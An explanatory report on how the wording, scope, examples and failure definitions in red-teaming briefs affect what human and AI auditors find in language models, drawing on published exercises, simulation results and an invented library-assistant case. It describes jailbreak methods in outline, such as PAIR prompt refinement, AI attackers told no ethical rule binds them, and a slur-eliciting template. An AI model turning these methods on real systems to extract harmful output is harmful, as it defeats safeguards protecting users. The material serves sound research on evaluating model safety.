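# How Task Design, Seed Examples and Definitions of Failure Shape What Red-Teamers and Auditors Find in Language Models

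## How a red-teaming or auditing exercise works

Red-teaming a language model means testing it by trying to make it behave in harmful or unwanted ways. A tester types a request, reads the model's answer, decides whether something went wrong, and tries again. AI companies do this before they release a model and often afterwards. A US executive order of 2023 defined AI red-teaming as a structured search for an AI system's flaws and weak points, often carried out under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) quote that definition and complain that it leaves open most of what a tester would need to know, starting with which behaviours to look for.

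The term "red team" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used it for the group that modelled the Soviet Union, while a blue team stood for the United States. Computer security borrowed the practice, and language-model testing borrowed it from there. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study based on interviews with 22 practitioners, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that this history led the field to see harm as something a hostile person extracts from a system, so it tends to overlook everyday failures that affect ordinary users.

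Definitions of "red-teaming" and "audit" vary. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with dozens of practitioners to define red-teaming as limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) includes AI testers as well as human ones. The meaning of "audit" varies even more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word for rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against standards, with access to non-public information, and some security writers insist that red-teaming "is not an audit". This report uses "audit" more broadly, to mean any systematic search for a model's failures, whether or not the searcher plays an adversary. The auditor is whoever does the searching, and the target model is the model under test.

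### The loop

The organisation running a red-teaming exercise decides much of it before testing begins. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with outside experts. The company chooses the testers and which version of the model they can access, gives them an interface and written instructions, and afterwards turns their findings into repeatable evaluations. The instructions may describe the model and its safeguards, list the priority risk areas, and set a format for reporting results.

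*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) probably still gives the fullest account of what red-teamers do during an exercise. It describes one run at the AI company Anthropic with 324 American crowdworkers. Each worker read a brief asking her to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", with a few example topics. She noted her planned approach, sent a message, received two answers and marked the more harmful one. After a few such turns, she rated her own success from 0 to 4 and started a new conversation, typically on another topic. The workers produced 38,961 attacks in this way.

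Without the particulars, the loop looks like this:

1. The auditor reads the instructions.
2. She chooses a test, meaning one input to the target model.
3. She sees the output.
4. She judges it.
5. She saves it or discards it.
6. She picks the next test in the light of the last, and goes back to step 3.

Because of the sixth step, the tests in an audit are far from a random sample of the questions people might ask. Each test depends on the ones before it, so an early influence on the auditor can still affect tests much later. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a study of people using the auditing tool AdaTest++, describes two activities that inform each other: foraging, in which the auditor probes for failures, and sensemaking, in which she revises her picture of how the model behaves. When she finds a failure, she guesses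 at its cause, and the guess gives her ideas for many more tests.

An AI system can take the auditor's place and follow the same steps, with a grader's score replacing a person's impression. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which one language model reads adapted versions of instructions that organisations wrote for human testers, then drafts attack prompts. An automatic procedure refines the prompts against the target, and another model grades each answer on a ten-point scale, where a score of six or more counts as a success.

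Auditors receive their instructions at step 1, but the instructions affect every choice of test, because auditors use them to decide what is worth trying. Across 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues found instructions ranging from open invitations to surface any harmful behaviour to briefs on a single risk area, such as medicine. Auditors may not test what a brief leaves out. In the Anthropic exercise, Ganguli and colleagues deliberately kept the brief open to encourage creativity. They saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, even though the models had been trained partly on Python code. They think that a line about it in the instructions, or more expert testers, might have changed this.

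A seed failure is a known failure that someone shows the auditor before or during her search. She can copy or vary it when she chooses a test, and when she judges an output, it serves as an example of what the organisers regard as a failure.

The operational definition of failure is the rule that decides in practice whether an output counts as a failure, including who applies it and where the threshold lies. It first applies at step 4 and affects the later steps because auditors save what they judged to be failures and tend to follow up on what they saved. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on each worker's own sense of it. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, part of the judging happens after the campaign, when staff decide which examples fall under an existing policy, whether they break it, and, if no policy applies, whether to write one. Alvarado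 Garcia and colleagues argue that red-teamers construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics. That seems right for contested harms such as offensive language, but much less so for plain errors of fact.

### Two briefs for one library assistant

A small invented case makes it easier to keep the terms apart. A town library has put a question-answering assistant on its website, wants to know how the assistant fails, and hires two auditors, Marta and Owen, for an hour each. Because the library is imaginary, it can come with something no real audit has, a complete list of the ways in which the assistant goes wrong:

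- It gives the wrong opening hours for public holidays.
- It misstates the fines on children's cards.
- It recommends books that do not exist.
- It tells anyone who asks what a named neighbour has on loan.
- It suggests gory thrillers to a child who has given her age.
- It advises on doses of medicine when it should point to the reference desk.
- It makes up local history.
- It misreads questions in clumsy English and answers some other question.

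Marta's brief reads: "Check the assistant's information on opening hours, loans and fines. A failure is any answer that contradicts our printed rules. For example, it listed us as open on Easter Monday, when we are closed." She starts from the example and asks about Christmas Eve, New Year's Day and the summer bank holiday. Most of the answers are wrong. She moves on to fines, notices errors about children's cards, and asks more questions about those. She also asks how long she may keep a guide to the town's canals. The assistant gives the correct loan period but also names a second guide that doesn't exist. The loan period matches the printed rules, so Marta marks the answer as a pass. After an hour she has asked 40 questions and saved 24 failures.

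Owen's brief reads: "Find anything the assistant does that could mislead or harm a member of the public. Use your judgement." It contains no example. He asks about his mother's tablets, then about his neighbour's loans, then poses as a nine-year-old. He doesn't think to ask about Easter Monday. Many of his ideas don't produce a failure. He also asks 40 questions and saves ten failures, including an invented novel and a medieval siege of the town that never happened.

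Marta and Owen tested the same assistant, but their lists have no entries in common. The library would correct its calendar based on Marta's list, but might take the assistant offline based on Owen's.

A failing test is an input whose output the auditor judged a failure. A failure mode is a kind of failure that many failing tests can share. Marta's questions about Christmas Eve and New Year's Day are two failing tests that share one failure mode. Yield is the number of failing tests found for a given effort, here an hour's work. Coverage is the share of the target model's failure modes, within a stated scope, that the exercise has found. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

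Now suppose that the library is impressed by Marta's longer list and hires Owen again the following week, this time with her brief.

| Audit | Attempts | Failing tests in the hour (yield) | Attack success rate | Failure modes found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, narrow brief | 40 | 24 | 60% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Owen, open brief | 40 | 10 | 25% | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Owen, Marta's brief | 40 | 22 | 55% | 2 of 8 | 25% |

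Owen's yield more than doubles, and the coverage of his audit falls by more than half. Judged by the number of failures he finds, he has become a better auditor, but the library learns less from his second visit about the range of ways its assistant can fail.

The numbers in this example were chosen to produce its result and are not evidence about real auditors. An open brief allows wide coverage but does not ensure it, and another invented example could just as easily show one doing badly. Something similar happened in the Anthropic exercise. Some workers found a template, which asked for an insulting term for a given group beginning with a given letter, and could produce many attacks quickly by changing the group and the letter. The brief was very open, but the company paid by the task, which rewarded speed. Feffer and colleagues, in their 2024 survey of such exercises, likewise report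 that testers short of time kept returning to whichever risk area most easily produced harmful outputs.

### What the numbers leave out

Yield and attack success rate often move together, as they do in the table, but they have different denominators. If Marta wrote a script that asked 400 questions in her hour and found 80 wrong answers, her yield would more than triple, but her success rate would fall from 60% to 20%.

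Researchers also disagree about what to count as an attempt, and the choice affects the success rate. Suppose the assistant answers a certain question wrongly one time in ten, and Owen asks it ten times. If he counts each answer separately, the expected success rate is 10%. But he could count the question as a success if any of the ten answers is wrong. The chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries, each with probability *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, or about 65% in this case. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Chu and colleagues had put 160 supposedly harmful requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, without any trick to get round its safeguards, and reported a success rate of 31% with one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues drew fifty answers to each request, counted a request as a success if any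 answer succeeded, and got 83%. They also used a different judge and a setting that makes the model's answers more random, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap, but it clearly explains much of it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists the choice between counting answers and counting requests among the details a study must record so that others can check it. Here, every answer counts as an attempt.

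Some purposes don't require a failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure can happen. If a library's assistant has told a stranger what a patron is reading, the library has a problem even if it happened only once.

Coverage is harder to measure. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for red-teaming by the public, uses the word for the aim of getting a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Measuring coverage as a share requires a full list of failure modes, which nobody has outside an invented example like the library. At best, one can estimate how much remains unfound. The share also depends on how finely failures are sorted. Somebody who treated each public holiday as a separate failure mode would credit Marta with far more than two. Coverage also gives a wrong closing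 time the same weight as a breach of privacy. A coverage figure therefore means little until its author has stated the scope and the way of sorting, and whoever wrote the brief largely sets the scope. Feffer and colleagues conclude from their simulations that coverage is more a design decision than a discovery. That fits the seven failure modes in the library example that one brief or the other revealed, but it does not explain the eighth. Owen's open brief allowed questions in clumsy English, but he and Marta both write fluently and neither thought of asking one.

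### Where a failure comes from

An auditor's final list can mix failures from different sources, and it helps to label each one by its source. The Easter Monday answer is a seed failure because Marta was given it in her brief, so it should not count towards her yield. Owen's question about his mother's tablets led to a self-generated failure, which comes from a test the auditor thought of and wrote. A discovered failure is one the auditor came across in material they did not write, such as a tool's suggestion, a log or ordinary use. If Marta had spent ten minutes with the log of last month's questions from the public, she might well have found a patron with little English asking how to renew a card and getting directions to the car park. This discovered failure would have exposed the failure mode that both auditors missed.

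These labels are also a convention. Ahmad and colleagues call finding a new risk "discovery" no matter who wrote the prompt, as everyday English would. Here the label depends on who wrote the test, even when the result is a surprise. If Marta had saved the canal guide that does not exist, it would have been a self-generated failure, although she was only asking about loan periods. Some cases fall between the labels, as when an auditor rewords a tool's suggestion or writes her own test based on the tool's idea. Rastogi and colleagues, who sorted failures by the method that produced the test, acknowledge that their count misses such indirect influence.

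A failure found in one exercise can also become a seed failure in the next. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce more prompts from those its red-teamers had written, then used the enlarged set for automated tests. The library would be doing the same on a small scale if it printed Owen's question about the tablets as an example in next year's audit brief.

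## How the wording and scope of the instructions change the results

The library's two briefs differed in scope, in whether they included an example and in how exactly they defined a failure. Real briefs differ in these ways and several others, usually all at once, so it is hard to tell what effect any one difference has. The most thorough attempt so far to separate these effects is a 2026 preprint by Feffer and colleagues, whose simulations start from five briefs used in real exercises with people. The attacker and the judge were both AI systems, so the success rates apply to human auditors only by analogy.

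### Five real briefs

In 2022, Anthropic gave its crowdworkers a 169-word brief asking them to elicit bad behaviour from the model. The company advised them to ask open questions about sensitive subjects and not to try to elicit swear words. It also suggested four things to try, including asking for help with a crime. Ganguli and colleagues did not assign particular sensitive subjects, partly to encourage creativity and partly because they worried that the task could harm the workers. They encouraged workers to choose topics they could tolerate.

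In 2021 researchers at Meta gave crowdworkers a narrower job: getting a chatbot to use offensive language. They divided this into hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, with a short definition of each. Workers judged whether each reply would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. They had to avoid openly offensive words of their own and keep each message to thirty words. They also had to disregard mistakes of spelling, grammar or fact, so a false but inoffensive reply did not count as a failure.

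The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote 373 words of instructions for a public competition with prize money and at least a thousand entrants. The targets were AI agents, systems that can act through software as well as answer questions. The organisers defined the categories of behaviour entrants should provoke, gave some examples, set rules of engagement and judged the entries themselves. They assumed entrants already knew how to break such systems.

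The other two briefs differ even more. In a 73-word brief, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, asked people who had encountered stereotypes about provincial universities to get a chatbot to produce such stereotypes. The other brief, from Gray Swan, an AI security company, was for professional security testers, who earned $2,000 for ten hours of looking for weaknesses in a computer system. Their instructions were to work as they normally would for a client, prioritize the most serious weaknesses, and destroy nothing.

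| Brief | Words | What to look for | Examples of what to try | Definition of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Any harmful or offensive answer | Yes | No |
| Meta | 138 | Offensive language | No | Yes |
| KAIST | 73 | Stereotypes about provincial universities | No, but separate hint cards | No |
| Gray Swan | 159 | Security weaknesses | No | No |
| UK AISI | 373 | Failures of AI agents | Yes | Yes |

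Success rates from Meta's exercise and the UK competition would measure different searches, even if the organisers had tested the same model.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which people ran 38 and the other 190 were automated. Three team members read overlapping batches of the instructions, then discussed their notes and reduced them to thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text of the instructions: how specific a risk it names, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines the harm. The other nine describe the rest of the exercise: the expertise required, the target and how the auditor accesses it, what the auditor may and may not do, the auditor's role, how the results are judged, the format of reports, the limits on time or queries, whether everyone works at the same time, and what the auditor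 receives for taking part.

Instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words, and exercises last from half an hour to two weeks. People are usually given limits, such as Gray Swan's rule against destruction, while AI attackers are often told that no ethical or legal rule binds them, perhaps because their own safety training would otherwise stop them. People tend to judge outputs after the attack, but an automated attacker often receives a score during the attack and uses it to write the next prompt.

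Feffer and colleagues ended their 2024 survey with questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, organisers should decide whether they want to illustrate a few flaws, look for a broad range, or assess one specific risk. If they choose a specific risk, they should be able to explain why they put it ahead of others and how much of it they would accept. The questions for the exercise itself cover the team, its resources, its access to the model and its methods. Only one question, about what participants are told, deals with instructions, and the thirteen dimensions are in effect a long answer to it.

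The review covers only what organisations have published. Some methods papers omit their prompts to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. At in-person sessions, organisers may also have given spoken explanations that no report records.

The preprint's title borrows the term "framing effect" from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1981 that people choose differently between the same options when the wording changes. The analogy is loose. A surgeon who describes an operation by its survival rate or its death rate is describing the same operation, but a brief about copyright sets a different task from one about self-harm, so different results are to be expected. Feffer and colleagues partly allow for this by testing two hypotheses. The first concerns the content of the request, meaning the risk domain and the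 risk granularity (how precisely the brief names the harm), and the second concerns its length, examples and definitions. Only the second resembles a framing effect in the strict sense, and the evidence for it is weaker.

### A simulation with 45 briefs

The simulation began with the five briefs above. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each brief to target a given harm while leaving the rest of the text mostly unchanged. The harms came from three risk domains in a published taxonomy: harm to autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. Each domain had three levels of granularity. Low-level briefs named only the domain. Medium-level briefs named a subdomain: loss of copyright for autonomy, loss of life for physical harm, and self-harm for psychological harm. High-level briefs kept the subdomain and added one specific request, such as how to make a particular poison. Combining the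 five briefs with three domains and three levels gave 45 versions.

The same model then acted as the attacker, reading each version and drafting 100 prompts. These failed when sent unchanged, so a published procedure called PAIR refined them against the target. The targets were five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: three from Mistral, GLM-4.7-Flash itself, and the larger GLM-5.2. With 45 versions, 100 prompts per version and five targets, there were 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced a usable result. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded them all, and the attacker and procedure also stayed the same throughout.

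About 17% of the attacks succeeded. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with the briefs sorted into equal thirds by length.

| Property of the brief | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity: low | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Granularity: medium | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Granularity: high | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Length: short | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
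| Length: medium | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Length: long | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| With examples | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Without examples | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| With a definition of harm | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Without a definition | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 | 18.7 |

In the last column, attacks succeeded most often with the vaguest briefs and least often with the moderately precise ones. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell as the brief became more precise. For psychological harm, it rose again with the most precise briefs, which accounts for the whole of that rise in the overall figures. Feffer and colleagues explain the difference by how strong each target model's defences are on a given subject. A well-defended model may refuse a request about a notorious poison, while a vaguer brief leads the attacker towards subjects where the model's defences are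 weaker. The results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation, since physical-harm attacks on it succeeded 13.9% of the time with the vaguest briefs and about 5% with the two more precise kinds.

The other targets fit less well. For autonomy, the paper cites two Mistral models on which success fell steadily as the briefs became more precise, but on the remaining three targets, medium precision had the highest success rate. For physical harm, the most precise briefs succeeded most often on one of the Mistral models. The most consistent pattern is the dip at medium precision for psychological harm, which appears on all five targets, although on GLM-4.7-Flash it is a tenth of a percentage point.

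Moving between the three levels can also change the topic, not just the precision of the instruction. The taxonomy places loss of copyright under "harm to autonomy", but it is an odd example of that harm, and an attacker who moves from one to the other has changed the subject. Each domain contributed only one subdomain and one specific request, so a different poison, or injury instead of death, might have given a different curve.

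Length had a larger effect than granularity. Short briefs led to an 18.0% success rate, medium ones to 14.9% and long ones to 19.2%, though for physical harm, success rose with length. The paper suggests that a short brief leaves the attacker free to use what it already knows and a long one supplies material for an elaborate pretext, while a medium one restricts the attacker without helping it much. Its three example briefs are meant to differ only in length, but they differ in nearly every respect, because the short one is a version of KAIST's brief, the medium one of Gray Swan's and the long one of Anthropic's.

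Success rates were higher with examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and lower with definitions (15.1%, against 18.7% without). Feffer and colleagues think an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas a definition draws a boundary that may trigger a refusal.

### What the statistical model adds

Raw averages can mislead when properties overlap. If most of the long briefs also contained examples, the two effects would look alike. Feffer and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model, which estimates all the influences together. Each attack enters as a success or a failure, and the model predicts the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In outline:

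log-odds of success = baseline + granularity + length + examples + definitions + domain + template + target

"Template" means which of the five original briefs a version came from. The model estimates a separate effect for each level of the four instruction properties. It treats the last three terms as adjustments that vary around zero, and estimates how much they vary. The adjustments keep the model from attributing a success to a property of the brief when the cause was a weak target.

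The analysis tested each property by removing it from the statistical model and measuring how much worse the model fitted the data. Removing length worsened the fit by far the most, with a test statistic of 151, compared with 26 for granularity, 11 for examples and 4 for definitions. All four passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though definitions only just did (*p* = 0.042). Long briefs have the higher raw average, but short ones have the higher average once the model adjusts for domain, template and target.

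The spread of the adjustments gives a rough comparison of how much the risk domain and the target model affect the success rate. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation is 0.214 for risk domain and 0.273 for target model. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds of success by *e*^0.214, or 1.24, for risk domain and by *e*^0.273, or 1.31, for target model. At the overall success rate of 17.2%, the odds are about 0.21, and these increases raise the rate to 20.5% and 21.4% respectively. The paper concludes that the risk domain matters nearly as much as the model under test.

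That holds for these five targets but probably not for others. Feffer and colleagues also ran the attacks on a proprietary frontier model, which they leave unnamed while the preprint is under review. When they added it as a sixth target, the standard deviation for target model rose from 0.273 to 1.742. A typical shift of target then multiplies the odds by about 5.7, a much larger effect than that of risk domain. They attribute the increase to the large gap in safety training between the frontier model and the rest. An organisation choosing between a well-defended model and a poorly defended one can therefore expect the model to matter more than the brief.

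The four instruction properties explain about 6% of the variance in the outcomes, and adding domain, template and target brings this to about 10%. The rest comes from differences between individual attacks that the statistical model does not describe. For comparison, the choice among the five open-weight targets explains only about 2%. The instructions are therefore little help in predicting whether a given attack will work, but over thousands of attacks their small influence can shift the reported rate, which is the figure readers usually see, by several points.

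### Examples and definitions: five texts are too few

The study assigned domain and granularity, so comparing levels of either is a proper experiment, with the caveat about changes of subject. It did not assign examples or definitions but labelled each version according to the brief it came from, so each contrast compares two original texts with three others.

The overlap between the two comparisons weakens the evidence further. UK AISI's brief has both examples and a definition, and KAIST's and Gray Swan's have neither, so each of these three falls on the same side in both comparisons. Only Anthropic's brief, which has examples but no definition, and Meta's, which has a definition but no examples, change sides. If each template supplied about the same number of valid attacks, the published averages imply that versions of Anthropic's brief succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than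 versions of Meta's. The finding that examples and definitions have opposite effects therefore depends on the difference between these two briefs.

The gap could have other causes. Meta's workers had to write short messages and avoid openly offensive words, and at least one rewritten version keeps both rules. Several of the opening prompts that Feffer and colleagues print for Meta's template are one-line complaints about feeling low or tired, with no request for anything harmful. The two rules would explain such prompts at least as well as a definition would.

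The labels also do not match the text the rewriting model received. It received a definition of the harm in all 45 cases. A published version of Anthropic's brief, which the paper counts as having no definition, contains that definition word for word, and so does a version of KAIST's. At the high level of granularity, the model also received a specific example of the harm. That example appears in published versions of Meta's and KAIST's briefs, both of which the paper counts as having no example. If a definition lowered success, the difference between these groups would understate its effect. But it is at least as likely that the difference has little to do with definitions.

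Feffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of the frontier model as rewriter and attacker. Success rates rose, and granularity and length remained significant, but examples (*p* = 0.083) and definitions (*p* = 0.182) did not. When they dropped the template adjustment, everything was significant at *p* < 0.001. They correctly argue that with only five templates, the adjustment and the two features overlap in the differences they explain. Without the adjustment, however, the analysis counts thousands of attacks as independent evidence about features that vary among just five texts, which makes the results look more certain than they are. When the frontier model was the only target, examples and definitions did reach significance, but length, the strongest influence in the main analysis, did not (*p* = 0.328).

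The paper concedes most of this. It calls the evidence on length, examples and definitions observational, notes that the briefs with definitions may have been worse in some other way, and describes the whole simulation as a proof of concept. Experiments that give people the same task with and without examples are better evidence on the effect of examples.

### An AI attacker reading a brief meant for people

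People who accept a red-teaming job generally do it, but GLM-4.7-Flash refused to write attacks when allowed to reason before answering, and Feffer and colleagues had to switch its reasoning off. This difference affects how to interpret the result on definitions. The target never sees the instructions, so if a definition triggers a refusal, as Feffer and colleagues suggest, it must either make the attacker hold back or lead it to write attacks that the target recognises more easily. The first effect has no obvious equivalent in crowdworkers. A clear definition of hate speech might just as well help crowdworkers decide which partial successes to follow up.

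The briefs also suit an AI attacker poorly in smaller ways. KAIST's participants had hint cards, but the attacker saw only a placeholder. Gray Swan's brief includes rules about restarting machines and contacting the university, which are irrelevant to a model that is writing prompts for a chatbot. Feffer and colleagues chose briefs written for humans because instructions for automated attackers are too closely tied to their software for anyone to change one property at a time. They also state that simulations cannot replace research with people, and they hope theirs will prompt such research.

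The researchers asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models and left those models out when they received no reply. They also compressed some of the open models to save computing power. Compression may have weakened the safeguards, but the researchers argue that people with modest resources use compressed models as well.

### More successes, or more kinds of failure?

Feffer and colleagues count successful attacks, not failure modes, so their conclusion about coverage goes beyond what they measured, though it may still be right. In the sample opening prompts they print, the vaguest briefs on physical harm led to prompts about burglary, vandalism, assault and forged documents as well as weapons. The most precise briefs led mainly to prompts about bombs, poisons and other means of killing. The precise briefs seem to have narrowed the search, but Feffer and colleagues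 print only two or three prompts for each brief and did not sort the successful attacks by kind.

The samples also show that the attacker did not always stay within the scope of the brief. Some prompts from the copyright version of UK AISI's brief asked about making illegal drugs, and one from the general version on autonomy asked for an explanation of climate change. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the model resisted or that the attacker never made a serious attempt, and a success listed under one risk domain may belong to another. The paper also acknowledges that a different judge might have produced completely different rates, and it uses the rates only as a rough guide to where results differ.

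### The case for publishing the brief

The paper draws a practical conclusion that does not depend on the disputed effects. If the instructions can shift the success rate at all, nobody can interpret a rate without knowing the instructions, and rates from exercises with different instructions are not comparable. Finding few harms in some area is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. An exercise cannot show that a harm is absent if its instructions never asked anyone to look for it. The same applies to automated red-teaming, since someone still writes the instructions.

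Rewriting a brief is also far cheaper than using a stronger attacker, and the paper recommends it to organisers who are finding too few problems. A developer who wanted a reassuringly low count could instead rewrite the brief so that testers find fewer, which is a further reason to ask for its text.

Publishing a brief full of specific harms and tactics may help someone who wants to cause those harms. Feffer and colleagues propose that organisations with this concern should at least describe their brief on the thirteen dimensions, so that safety teams, regulators and reviewers can tell what the auditors were looking for. That would be much better than a report that mentions red-teaming and gives no instructions, but it cannot fully replace the text. For example, a reader who knew only that a brief was labelled "no definition" in their study would not learn that the attacker had read one.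 Feffer and colleagues include all 45 versions in their supplementary material, and the mismatch between label and text was discovered because some of those versions appear in full in the preprint.

### Broad and narrow briefs in turn

These findings don't settle how broad a brief should be. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues point out that a vague brief avoids steering testers towards what the organisers already worry about, but may produce findings with little bearing on how people will really use the system. In the simulations, the better choice varied with the risk domain and the target, and an organiser is unlikely to know in advance how well the target guards a subject.

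Ganguli and colleagues, who chose the broad brief, were not sure they had the balance right. They suggest combining it with having testers work through a list of known harms. Their data give reasons for using both. Reviewers who sorted a sample of the attacks using a fixed list of twenty topics often needed the label "Other", so an exercise that kept to the list would have missed some attacks. But the company's staff, testing informally, got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the data that crowdworkers produced under the open brief.

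An organiser can also use both kinds of brief in turn. Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini (2025), in *DAMAGeR*, a tutorial for a computational linguistics conference, planned an hour of live red-teaming for 30 to 50 people in three rounds. Participants first work in pairs without restriction, then the pairs concentrate on a specific risk, and finally larger groups test whatever they like. After each round, everyone discusses which techniques worked and which topics brought out bad behaviour. Participants test for about fifteen minutes at a time, partly to limit how much unpleasant material they see at once.

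The order seems sensible because participants try their own ideas before the organisers name a risk, and when the restriction lifts, they can apply what they learned in the narrow round elsewhere. But a group that has just heard about a successful trick in a discussion may spend the next round repeating it. Nagireddy and colleagues describe how to run the rounds but give no count of what each one found, so it is unclear whether three short rounds find more kinds of failure than an hour with one good brief.

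## What happens when auditors are given known failures

Marta's brief told her about Easter Monday, and she spent most of her hour on the calendar and the fines. An organiser may give auditors known failures to show what counts as a failure, or to save them from finding the same ones again. The simulations with AI attackers could not settle whether this helps a person's search or narrows it. The most direct evidence comes from two small studies in which Rastogi and colleagues watched twelve people audit language models with a tool called AdaTest++. This evidence is early. In *Supporting Human-LLM collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, a short summary of the work, Rastogi (2023) notes that GPT-3 was then the latest GPT model. Newer models have long since replaced the ones audited, but the way people respond to examples has probably changed less.

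### How AdaTest works

AdaTest++ extends AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) introduced in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. They started from the observation that a language model can quickly write hundreds of tests, many of which make no sense, and that people are slow to write tests but can see at a glance whether one makes sense.

One of their targets was a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a piece of text as positive, negative or neutral. A test for it consists of an input and an expectation about the output, for example that the classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The work then goes in a loop:

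1. The auditor opens a topic folder that holds a few tests.
2. The tool picks some of them, seven by default, and passes them as an unfinished list to a language model, which adds a similar item. The tool repeats this until it has, typically, between 25 and 150 new tests.
3. It runs them all on the target model, scores each by how badly the target failed or how close it came to failing, and puts the highest scores at the top.
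4. The auditor reads the top few. She throws out tests with a wrong expectation or on another subject, and saves the rest, perhaps in a new subfolder.
5. The saved tests join the pool from which the tool draws its next seven.

The tests an auditor saves shape the suggestions she gets next. For one participant, each saved test brought the suggestions closer to a clear failure. The first suggestion the participant accepted was "This is not good", which the classifier labeled correctly, with 0 confidence that the text was positive. That confidence rose to 0.28 for a sentence about disappointing pizza, 0.6 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

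The target model passed the starting tests in the main experiment, so they were not seed failures. Ten people with a background in machine learning began each task with four passing tests on a topic and had eight minutes to find failures. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an older method in which testers write templates by hand. They had four passing tests with either tool, so the result measures the effect of the tool, not the seeds.

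Ribeiro and Lundberg worried that if a striking early failure took the most influential place in every later list, the language model's suggestions could all come out alike. So the tool adds random noise to the scores, skips any given test a quarter of the time, and penalises tests that resemble one it has already picked. It also asks for one new item at a time, since a model that writes a long list tends to drift towards a single subject. The tool has no such safeguard for the human auditor, who reads the same striking failure.

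### What AdaTest++ adds

AdaTest suggests tests that resemble the ones an auditor has saved, but she can't tell in what respect. Rastogi and colleagues added a box where she can type a request, such as "Write sentences about friendship". They also wrote request templates for her to complete. Some describe the test she wants by its style and subject or by a phrase it must contain, and one supplies a sentence with a gap for the language model to fill. She can also ask for variations on tests she has selected, or for a list of the kinds of test a subject allows.

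AdaTest++ shows a tree of all the folders, with the number of passing and failing tests in each, so that auditors can see what they have already tested. They can also mark a test "not sure" instead of pass or fail.

### Six researchers, first without known failures and then with them

The templates came from the first study. Six researchers, each with more than seven years' work on the social impact of algorithms, thought aloud while auditing a sentiment classifier. Three audited a general-purpose classifier and three audited one for employee reviews. After a demonstration, they spent 20 minutes looking for failures from scratch, then 20 minutes building on some failure modes already included in another version of the tool.

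This is nearly the comparison one would want, but Rastogi and colleagues set out to learn how experts audit, so they report strategies from the whole session and don't count the failures found in each half. Sometimes the experts drew on what they already knew, for instance that such models have trouble with negation. At other times they reasoned from a failure to its cause. One found that the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. To check such guesses, three of the six wanted more tests similar to a few failures they had chosen. This suggests at least some experts treat a known failure as a sign of a wider problem, though the account doesn't separate the failures they found from the ones already in the tool.

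Counting the failures found in each half would not have settled the matter either, because the researchers always worked without known failures first. By the second half they had had 20 minutes' practice and formed their own hunches, and they may have used up their easiest ideas. Practice could therefore explain a rise in the number of failures found, and tiredness could explain a fall. Reversing the order for everyone would have been worse, because the researchers would have remembered the known failures when they were supposed to work without them. A better design would add a group that gets no known failures in either half, to show the effect of practice alone.

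Ribeiro and Lundberg had a similar problem, but they estimated its size. They asked 24 people with no technical background to find harmless political statements that a moderation model would classify as toxic. For each of two topics, participants always worked for five minutes without suggestions before working for ten with AdaTest. They found ten times as many failures per minute with the tool. Some of this gain might have come from practice, so Ribeiro and Lundberg compared participants' unaided work on the first topic with their unaided work on the second. Based on the improvement, they put a loose upper limit of 2.5 times on the gain from learning about the model, which would leave at least a fourfold gain that this learning doesn't explain.

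In a real audit, as opposed to an experiment, it is probably better to show the auditor known failures only after she has worked without them, so that she can finish her own list before seeing anyone else's ideas. The library could have let Marta work for half an hour before showing her the Easter Monday answer, though she might have spent some of that time finding it herself.

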